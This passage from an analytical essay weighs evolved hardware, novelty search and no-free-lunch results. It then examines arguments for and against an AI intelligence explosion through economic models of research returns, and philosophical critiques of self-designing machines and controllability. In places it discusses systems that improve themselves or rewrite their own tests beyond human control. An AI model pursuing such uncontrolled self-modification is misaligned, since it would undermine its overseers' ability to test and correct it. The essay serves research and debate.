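The circuit was also fragile. It worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but began to falter when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. In a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

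Thompson did not try a second chip in this experiment but expected small differences between chips to cause the same trouble. He proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages. A conventional circuit works on other chips because its designer uses only behaviour that all of them share. An evolved circuit may depend on anything that was present during the tests, so the tests have to include the variations it must tolerate.

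### When the goal misleads

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that selection for a fixed goal often discards candidates that have what the current leader lacks, because the intermediate steps to an ambitious goal need not resemble it. For example, someone caught in a Chinese finger trap has to push their fingers inwards before they can pull them out, but a score for progress towards freedom would penalise that first move.

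Their alternative, novelty search, leaves the goal out of selection and rewards whatever behaves differently from everything before it. The program runs each new candidate and records what it did. It then finds the k most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries, and averages their distances:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ<sub>i</sub>)

Here x is the new behaviour and the μ<sub>i</sub> are its k nearest neighbours. Candidates with a high ρ reproduce, and the most unusual ones enter the archive. The program still checks each candidate against the goal, but uses the result only to determine when to stop.

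Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A small neural network steered each robot, and evolution altered the network. In some runs the program favoured robots that finished near the goal, and in others it favoured those that finished far from where earlier robots had. In a third set of runs, it picked parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

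| Maze | Selection for closeness to the goal | Selection for novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

Novelty search was also faster on the medium maze, taking 18,274 trials on average, while rewarding closeness to the goal took 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than picking parents at random, because robots had to move away from the goal before they could reach it. Lehman and Stanley then evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot. Across 50 runs of each method, the robots from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, and those from selection for distance walked 2.88 metres. Early controllers that swing the legs rhythmically tend to fall over, so selection for distance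 discards them even though walking depends on that rhythm.

The hard maze was designed to be misleading, and its walls helped novelty search. An enclosed maze has a limited number of places to finish, and the goal is one of them. With two walls gone, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search nearly always failed. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is the better method. Both methods are also forms of evolution, so the result is not evidence against human designers. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more broadly that scoring progress towards a goal helps less as the goal becomes more ambitious. This is plausible for goals whose early stages nobody can foresee, but experiments with a few mazes and a walking robot cannot show how common such goals are.

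Lehman and Stanley also hoped to reproduce open-endedness, the way life on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years. Earlier attempts relied on artificial worlds. In Tierra, a system from the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for the resources of a virtual computer. Parasites appeared, then hosts immune to them, but Tierra and similar worlds eventually produced little that was new. Lehman and Stanley suggest defining open-endedness as the continual production of novelty, whereas the more common definition also requires the new forms to be adaptive. They admit that a program could meet their definition by endlessly evolving robots that stop in slightly different places, which no observer would find interesting. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of stepping stones but also scores each version on programming tasks.

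### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

It would be convenient if some form of search worked well on every problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no method has an advantage across all of them. They considered a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem f gives every candidate a score. An algorithm a uses the scores so far to choose the next candidate and never tests the same one twice. Let d be any particular sequence of scores from m tests. Then for any two algorithms a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>:

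Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a<sub>2</sub>)

The sum runs over all possible problems. Averaged over every one of them, all algorithms perform equally well, including random search.

For example, if there are three designs and each either works or doesn't, there are eight possible problems. Any method that tests two of the designs finds a working one in six of the eight. Basing the second choice on the first result makes no difference, because each untested design works in exactly half of the problems that fit that result.

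Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorems do not imply that real problems are spread evenly over all possible ones. The even average is a way to compare algorithms, and an algorithm's performance in practice depends on how well it suits the problems people give it. But the uneven spread of real problems does not by itself justify any particular method, because some uneven mixtures favour a program that always moves towards worse scores. A defender of genetic algorithms has to identify the feature of real problems that makes these algorithms work well on them.

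Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, help to identify that feature. If the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well across it only when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. They report that the kinds of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to have this property. Shuffling would destroy any tendency for similar candidates to get similar scores. On Thompson's chip, small improvements could accumulate because circuits that differed by a few bits often behaved alike.

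The theorems also apply to human designers, whose methods work only on problems that fit what they know. But the theorems do rule out the claim that evolution needs no knowledge. Selection doesn't need a model of how a design works, but it does need an encoding in which small changes often make small differences. Wolpert and Macready also warn against generalising from an algorithm's performance on a few sample problems, which is a reason for caution about the maze results.

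### People still choose the encoding and the goal

A fair objection is that people did much of the design work in these experiments. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the score depended only on whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for partial success. His later score needed two carefully measured constants. Without them, circuits that simply passed the input to the output earned a few points, and the population got stuck there. Lehman and Stanley chose to describe each robot by where it finished. When they used its distance from the goal instead, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Lem's farm would also have relied on scientists to pick the phenomena and the first set of variables, because he thought starting from nothing might take as long as biological evolution had.

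This is a good objection to the idea that evolution removes the need for a designer, but a weaker one to the claim that evolution can do the part of the work designers find hardest. Thompson knew how to recognise a circuit that could tell two tones apart, but he could not have designed the one that evolved. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, divides the work in the same way. A language model proposes the changes, and people supply the test.

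The test also has to be quick. Thompson's took five seconds per circuit. If it had taken a month, 5,000 generations would have taken more than 400 years, even if all 50 circuits in each generation were tested at once.

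## The case that self-improvement feeds on itself, and the case that it runs down

Thompson's genetic algorithm produced better circuits over 5,000 generations, but those circuits did nothing to improve the algorithm, which stayed the same. Bridges and jet engines likewise do little to help people design the next ones. An intelligence explosion would need a product that helps design the next one, so the argument for such an explosion starts with machines that design machines.

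### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
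4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, and the next two are hard to dispute. The fourth has a gap. The first ultraintelligent machine could build a machine better than itself, but the argument doesn't show how much better, or how long the work would take. If each successor is a smaller advance than the one before, later machines may never be much better than the first.

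The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010):

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise assumes that no disaster or decision stops the work. Chalmers thought a decision not to build such machines was the likeliest obstacle.

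Chalmers supports the first premise with evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce it faster, unless evolution needed extraordinary luck or a history too long to repeat. The second premise relies on the fact that people can usually improve a program once it works. Copying a brain neuron by neuron would be an exception, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

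The third premise, and therefore the whole argument, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never reaches 22%.

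Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose ability was only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, yet who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when none of the easy discoveries had been made. Thorstad adds that the example concerns skill at design, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but lacked that skill. Both objections are sound, but although they leave the thesis unsupported, they don't refute it.

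### Does evolution improve its own procedure?

Life has evolved for more than three billion years without such an explosion, so anyone who predicts one from machines needs to explain why they would be different. Yudkowsky offered an explanation in a series of essays in 2008. Natural selection improves organisms, but it stays nearly fixed because the organisms do almost nothing to improve it. A machine that rewrites its own rewriting program changes the process that improves it, so each gain can speed up the next. Yudkowsky later described this as reinvestment, with the machine using its gains in intelligence to become more intelligent. He expected such a loop either to die out quickly or to take off, since a steady pace between the two would require an unlikely balance.

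Evolution has changed its own procedure several times, and Yudkowsky acknowledged sex as an exception. Without sex, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete, and one lineage usually displaces the other. Sex can combine both in one descendant. Animal development has also changed, for instance by linking the growth of an animal's legs.

Mutation rates also evolve. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor, and the experiment has run for tens of thousands of generations. In half of the populations, faults in DNA repair spread and raised the mutation rate, in some cases about a hundredfold. Those populations gained fitness only slightly faster than the others, and the gains slowed in all twelve. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and in at least one population later mutations partly reversed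 the increase in the mutation rate.

Selection acts on evolvability only indirectly. A faulty repair gene spreads when it shares a cell with a useful mutation that it helped to cause. In a sexual species, gene reshuffling soon separates the gene from the mutation. Engineers can test an improver directly by checking how good the next improver is, as the experimenters did with RSI2.

Yudkowsky's contrast therefore holds as a difference in speed and directness, but not as an absolute one. The bacteria also show that a procedure can generate changes a hundred times faster while improving its products only a little faster.

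### When progress speeds up and when it slows down

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a simple example of both outcomes. An automated researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the next two take three and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

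Economists describe this with an equation:

dS/dt = R<sup>λ</sup> · S<sup>1−β</sup>

S is the level of the software, on a scale where doubling S doubles the amount of thinking the same computers can do. R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

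Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, R grows in proportion to S. In units that make the two equal, dividing by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt)/S = S<sup>λ−β</sup>

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ/β is above 1, stays constant if it is 1, and falls if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

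| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 42 months | 20 years |

In the top row, S becomes infinite after 7.7 years, which is impossible, so the equation must fail before then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits. A millionfold gain is about twenty doublings, which would take a little over seven years in the top row.

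A λ of 1.2 simplifies the arithmetic but would mean that researchers make each other more productive. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, in which case progress accelerates only if β is less than λ. Forethought sets λ to 1. Each doubling then takes 63% as long as the last if λ/β is 3, and 35% longer if it is 0.7. Even though progress slows at a ratio of 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year if the first doubling took one month.

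### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. People catch the easy fish first, and the rest take longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Faster researchers would still face this problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make.

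Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so keeping up the pace took about eighteen times the effort. But the number of transistors doubled more than twenty times over the same period, while effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of the number of transistors, or a λ/β of about 5 in the model. Falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion if the product also does the research, but chips did not do the research, so the industry had to keep hiring.

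Thorstad has a better argument about how long such growth can last. In 1960 a well-known model of world population, fitted to accelerating growth, projected an infinite population by 2026, but the actual population is a little over eight billion. Similarly, a λ/β above 1 today is weak evidence of its value after software has improved a thousandfold, because the ratio has to fall as the software approaches its limits. Forethought accepts this, but sees no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability.

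Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in playing strength, as measured by ratings. But ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by about ten, so this evidence is less damaging than it sounds. Chalmers had already warned that the argument that self-improvement feeds on itself can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The growth model avoids this problem by measuring research output.

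### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate λ/β before AI systems do all the research. When growth is steady, the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of research effort (R) equals β times the growth rate of software (S). The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the ratio at 1.07 by dividing a 0.92 annual growth rate in efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, by a 0.86 growth rate in research staff. The table compares this with other published estimates.

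| Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly when running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds of software, with allowances for new abilities | none given | 1–4 |

The last row is Forethought's estimate. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The evidence is also poor, because the number of researchers is a rough measure of effort and Tadepalli's two growth rates cover different periods.

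Tadepalli argues that one ratio isn't enough and treats efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency is how much research a given computer can do on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks hold up progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks.

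Thorstad describes the first of these problems as a bottleneck. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up but the rest cannot, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This limit assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. In Tadepalli's model, the maximum is 1/(1−α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup> times what people could do alone, where α is the share of tasks that AI can perform and σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. With α at 0.9, the maximum is ten if σ is zero, which matches Thorstad's figure, and about 370 if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. The severity of the bottleneck therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

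Tadepalli's central estimates are above the threshold of 1 for both efficiency (1.07) and capability (3.45). But when Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both were above 1 in only 49% of the draws. Tadepalli points out that this figure reflects only the spread of the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more informative findings are that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws and that estimates of its growth differ by a factor of ten.

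In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They measure AI systems by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They put the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. By their figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and the company's models gained 16 points over the relevant period, which comes to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, but also expect the gain per point to rise. Their calculation suggests that the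 loop was too weak to sustain itself in 2026.

### Experiments need hardware

All these estimates come from years when laboratories' computing power was growing, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computing power. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so a million automated researchers with too few computers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Forethought lowers its estimate of λ/β from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 if hardware stays fixed.

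The size of the effect depends on whether thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this in two ways. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, so researchers can make up for a shortage of computers by thinking harder. Their second model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, and it shows almost no substitution, so extra researchers add little without more computers. The same kind of data thus supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress needs experiments at full scale.

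Forethought gives several reasons to think that it often does not. More efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also find mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. Training a new model can take months, but laboratories could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the training.

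One historical reconstruction makes these replies less convincing. Tadepalli reports that it found a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose benefit depends on the scale of computing account for a factor of 2,700, and the rest account for a factor of only about 2.6. If the scale-dependent improvements stopped when computers stopped growing, the remaining progress would give a λ/β of only about 0.1. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have looked for algorithms suited to larger computers because they expected to have larger computers every year, and that with fixed hardware they might look for other improvements and find more.

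Past data cannot easily separate these explanations. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that claims about a software-driven intelligence explosion rest on weak data and faulty models, and recommends targeted experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest one in which a laboratory randomly assigns its teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing power. They admit it would be expensive, although AI systems could stand in for some of the human researchers.

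In practice, hardware would not stay fixed either. More capable AI systems bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. That makes acceleration more likely, but it also makes the pace depend on factories and power stations.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular body and environment, so nobody can increase it just by improving the brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Most of what makes people capable also lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and other people, so in his view a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings. No individual human has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and Chollet expected that no individual machine would either.

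Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that training took AlphaGo far beyond human players because it only had to deal with the game of Go, and each finished game gave a clear result. Software engineering and AI research are much more complicated, and it is harder to tell what would count as an improvement.

Chalmers's argument can work without general intelligence. It needs only one ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Programming is a better candidate than most because programs run in an artificial environment where tests can give quick results. Chollet's objection then applies mainly to the link. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities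 can accelerate without the broad ones, for example if the broad ones need data that no algorithm can supply. Even the narrow acceleration may be brief, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, can only become twice as fast.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, thought innovation depends on too many separate contributions for one project to outgrow the rest of the world. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s and deliberately used its own tools to build better ones. Those tools were far ahead of their time, but the laboratory didn't pull away from the rest of the computer industry, which supplied most of what it needed and went on to develop its ideas.

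This objection is strong against a single program improving itself in isolation, but weaker against a company that can run a large population of AI researchers. Forethought calculated in 2025 that the computers needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies could divide up their work as an economy does, but they would still depend on people for chips, electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least twenty data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

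## The case that the programme rests on conceptual mistakes

People who favour design, those who favour evolution and those who expect an intelligence explosion disagree about which process will produce better machines, but they all assume that organisms and machines can be compared on the same scale. A group of philosophers, most of whom wrote about nanotechnology in the 2000s, think this assumption is mistaken. At the time, the US National Science Foundation was promoting the "convergence" of nanotechnology with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and Drexler's molecular factories were the best-known picture of where that might lead.

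Conceptual mistakes vary in severity. The most serious kind would mean that a self-designing machine is impossible in the way a square circle is. With a less serious mistake, people could build the machine but not control it. With the mildest, they could build a workable machine but would describe it badly, which could still lead them to fund the wrong research.

### Evolution rewritten as engineering

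Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, start from Karl Popper's idea that every research programme rests on general beliefs about what the world is like. Experiments cannot test these beliefs, but philosophers can examine them and may find them inconsistent. Dupuy and Grinbaum think nanotechnology rests on the belief that living things are already a kind of artefact.

Dupuy and Grinbaum take their main evidence from a short history of life that the science-fiction writer and futurist Damien Broderick published in 2001. Broderick writes that "genetic algorithms in planetary numbers lurched about on the surface of the earth" for billions of years and manufactured bodies, until the living world amounted to a huge store of compressed information. Two pages later, he asks whether molecular machines designed by humans will skip "all this Darwinian wandering" and go directly to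 "design success". Dupuy and Grinbaum object that this question makes sense only because Broderick has already described life as an artefact, which a better craftsman might improve.

The description also reverses the history, since programmers named genetic algorithms after genes. Dupuy has compared this reversal to a routine by the Swiss clown Grock, who found his stool too far from the piano and strained to push the piano towards it. People who want to show that the mind is part of nature do something similar when they describe nature as if a mind had made it.

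The charge against Broderick is fair, but comparing evolution with design requires only a task and a way to measure success, not Broderick's description. The wait for three simultaneous mutations is the same whether or not anyone calls a bacterium an algorithm, and an engineer could measure how much blood Lem's electromagnetic heart pumped per unit of oxygen without believing that anyone designed the biological heart.

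The phrase "design success" is harder to defend. Evolution has no task, so anyone comparing it with design has to choose one, and the result depends on that choice, as it did with the mammoth's tusks. A claim that design beats evolution is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the task, but this is a fault of description that people can correct.

Dupuy and Grinbaum's charge is more effective against a popular argument for molecular manufacturing. Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, reports that Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky both answered sceptics by pointing to cells. Drexler suggested that anyone who doubted that artificial nanomachines could equal those in cells must believe cells contain "some special magic". Minsky thought our own cells prove that powerful microscopic machinery can exist. In 1981, Drexler had drawn up a table matching parts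 of cells to parts of factories, with collagen fibres as cables, enzyme binding sites as clamps and the genetic system as the control program.

Cells prove that molecular systems can build, repair and copy themselves, so such systems are not impossible in principle. But cells are evidence for rigid gears and robot arms only if they work the way those machines would, and Drexler's critics deny that they do. The argument from cells to such machines therefore depends on describing cells as factories. Bensaude-Vincent adds that the critics use the metaphor too. The chemist George Whitesides, one of Drexler's main opponents, also called proteins nanomachines, and disagreed with Drexler only about what sort of machine they are.

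### Surprise as a measure of success

Dupuy and Grinbaum's second argument is about control. In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann suggested that the simplest way to describe some kinds of behaviour may be to describe the structure that produces them. A few rules can specify how to recognise a triangle whatever its size and position. But there may be no way to specify the general ability to see that one thing looks like another, short of describing the network of nerve cells that has it. (Von Neumann also conjectured that above a certain threshold of complexity, machines could produce others more complicated than themselves.)

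An engineer normally starts with a function and looks for a structure that performs it. If nobody can state the function in advance, the engineer has to build the structure first and see what it does. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that the engineers of the future will "know they are successful when they are surprised by their own creations". These engineers would deliberately set off processes they could not control.

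Nordmann (2008) explains in *No Future for Nanotechnology?* why Dupuy thinks further research would not remove the danger. A complex system such as an ecosystem can absorb repeated disturbances with little visible change, then collapse when it passes a tipping point. Its resilience hides the coming collapse, so the warning signs appear too late. Dupuy regards this uncertainty as a property of the system itself, and expects nanotechnology to create more systems of this kind.

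Dupuy and Grinbaum base an ethical claim on this. When the stakes are high, people have a duty to foresee what their technology will do. But they can't foresee it if the technology sets off complex processes, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. They propose continually revising a picture of the future that is credible enough to act on, and either good enough to aim for or bad enough to avoid. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful* welcomed this advice, although its author admitted to skipping the philosophy and going straight to the conclusions. The reply is flippant, but it suggests that the advice can stand without the claim that engineers want to lose control.

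That claim does not distinguish between being unable to explain how a device works, being unable to predict what it will do in new conditions, and being unable to stop it. Thompson could not fully explain the evolved circuit and could not be sure how it would behave on another chip, but he could switch it off at any time. He had also specified the output he wanted and got it, so only the circuit's way of producing that output was a surprise. The makers of SICA, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, presumably hope for changes they would not have thought of, but they score every version on tasks they chose. In both cases, the engineers welcome an unexpected solution to a problem they have stated exactly. Novelty search comes closer to what Dupuy and Grinbaum describe, because it rewards unfamiliar behaviour for its own sake, but the program still checks whether the robot has reached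 the goal.

Nordmann (2008), in *Technology Naturalized*, raises another objection, that any successful technical system has to pass tests of robustness. He answers that this is Dupuy's point, and his own, because a technology built on surprise is untenable in the end. The insurer Swiss Re had similarly remarked that people cannot count on a technology whose value lies in surprising new properties. But this answer changes the prediction, because control is then lost only if the tests are too poor to keep unreliable systems out of use.

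Tests can miss faults. Thompson's did not cover the temperatures at which his circuit later faltered, and a short trial could easily miss a tipping point. Dupuy and Grinbaum's argument is therefore a good reason to test self-organising systems under a much wider range of conditions than ordinary machines, and to expect some faults to go undetected even then. It would be stronger against a system that could also rewrite its own tests. It doesn't show that self-designing systems are uncontrollable in general, and it gives no reason to think them impossible, since it assumes they can be built. Nordmann, who is sympathetic to Dupuy, remarks in a footnote that it is not yet clear whether engineers will be able to harness self-organisation at all.

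The argument also hardly applies to Drexler's self-copying assemblers, and Dupuy and Grinbaum say it doesn't depend on them. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet (2007), in *Nanomachine*, point out that Drexler wanted a machine whose every part does what its designer intended. The replicators that Freitas and Merkle recommend are so brittle that almost anything unexpected would stop them.

### Self-assembly and the clockwork machine

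Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet call Drexler's kind of machine Cartesian, after René Descartes, who compared animals to clockwork. The maker of such a machine builds each part separately, for one task, and then fits the parts together. The designer understands the whole because it contains only the parts and their planned connections.

Bensaude-Vincent (2006), in *Self-Assembly, Self-Organization*, argues that self-assembly contradicts this idea of a machine. Many of a cell's components come together roughly as if they had been shaken in a box, which would not work for the parts of a car. Their order comes from the interactions of a whole population of molecules, and no single molecule assembles the rest. In a Cartesian machine, every function must belong to some part, so assembly needs a special tool, such as Drexler's assembler, and any tendency of the other parts to stick together by themselves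 is a nuisance.

Bensaude-Vincent sets out the differences between the two kinds of design in a table, which she calls tentative.

| Living systems | Human technology |
|---|---|
| Work at the temperature of their surroundings, on little energy | Needs high temperatures and a lot of energy |
| Components move about, driven by heat | Components fluctuate little or not at all |
| Order arises out of noise | Noise is a nuisance |
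| Components change shape in response to their surroundings | Components are rigid |
| Surfaces stick together | Surfaces stay separate |
| The number of components varies | The number of components is fixed |
| Components carry the instructions for assembly | Instructions for assembly come from outside |
| Forces balance locally, and trial and error corrects mistakes | A central control directs the system |
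| Randomness makes the system robust | Redundancy makes the system robust |

The right-hand column describes a car factory well but technology in general poorly. Thompson's circuit, for example, came from trial and error and had no central control. The last row is also doubtful, because living things have a great deal of redundancy, including second kidneys and spare copies of genes. Bensaude-Vincent herself quotes two biologists who call redundancy a burden to communication engineers and a bonus in biology.

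She also describes what can go wrong when engineers treat a cell as a collection of separate devices. Synthetic biologists hope to build a library of standard pieces of DNA, each of which would do the same job wherever they put it. A team from Berkeley tried to make bacteria communicate through the tube that one bacterium uses to join itself to another. The synthetic circuits made so many bacteria join up that they formed large clumps, which the team found hard to separate. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet give an example from chemistry, a wheelbarrow-shaped molecule that Christian Joachim's group built. It did not move as its designers had predicted, partly because it bent where a real wheelbarrow would stay stiff.

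They look for a better idea of a machine in the work of the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who in 1958 distinguished abstract machines from concrete ones. The designer of an abstract machine works out each part separately, for a single function, and then protects the machine from its surroundings. A concrete machine works because of its surroundings. Simondon used the term "concretization" for the change from abstract to concrete, in which obstacles become conditions that make the machine work.

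His example is a turbine designed by the engineer Jean Guimbal. The problem was to make an electric generator small enough to fit inside a water pipe without its own heat destroying it. The conventional approach would be to shrink the generator first and then adapt it for use under water. Guimbal put the generator in an oil-filled casing inside the pipe and connected it to the turbine by a shaft. The water drives the turbine and also carries away the generator's heat, which would make it overheat in open air. The oil lubricates the generator, carries its heat to the casing and keeps the water out because it is at a higher pressure. When the turbine runs faster, the generator produces more heat, but the motion also stirs the oil and water more, which improves the cooling.

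The physicist Richard Jones similarly proposes that molecular machines should exploit the constant jostling and stickiness of molecules, as cells do.

Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet use the turbine to answer Dupuy. The inventor of a concrete machine doesn't fully know how it will behave until it runs. But its surroundings help to regulate it, so the inventor has more control over it than over an abstract machine in the same place. Bensaude-Vincent compares the designer of a self-assembling system to the pilot of a boat, who relies on winds and currents without commanding them but is still responsible for the voyage.

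The argument about self-assembly reveals a contradiction only in a narrow idea of what a machine is. Chemists who design self-assembling molecules have already given up the rule of one part for each function. A strictly Cartesian machine cannot assemble itself in the chemist's sense, but nothing in its definition prevents it from building another machine like itself. Robots in a factory could build more robots, while other machines made their parts and ran the mines and power stations. The network as a whole could then reproduce, although no single machine in it could do so alone. Drexler described such a network in *Engines of Creation*.

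Simondon does suggest one limit on what machines could do. He thinks people can invent machines that create the conditions for their own operation because people, as living beings, do the same. If only living beings could invent in this way, machines could not take over the inventive part of design. Thompson's experiment is evidence against such a limit. Most engineers treat electrical interference between neighbouring cells of a chip as an obstacle, but a genetic algorithm with no understanding produced a circuit that seems to have depended on it.

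### Organisms exist for their own sake

The most careful version of the critique goes back to Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 described an organism as an "organised and self-organising being". Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, develops the idea without Kant's wider philosophy. Machines and organisms both seem to have purposes, but a machine serves its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf. For example, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, whereas an air conditioner's pump helps to cool a room for the good of the air conditioner's owner.

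Nicholson traces this difference to how the two are organised. The parts of a clock exist before the clock does and stay the same if someone takes it apart. The parts of an organism produce and maintain one another. The heart supplies the lungs with blood, the lungs supply the heart with oxygen, and both steadily replace the materials they are made of. A switched-off thermostat is still a thermostat, but an animal that stops working soon decays. Frozen bacteria complicate this contrast, because they can stop nearly all activity and resume it years later.

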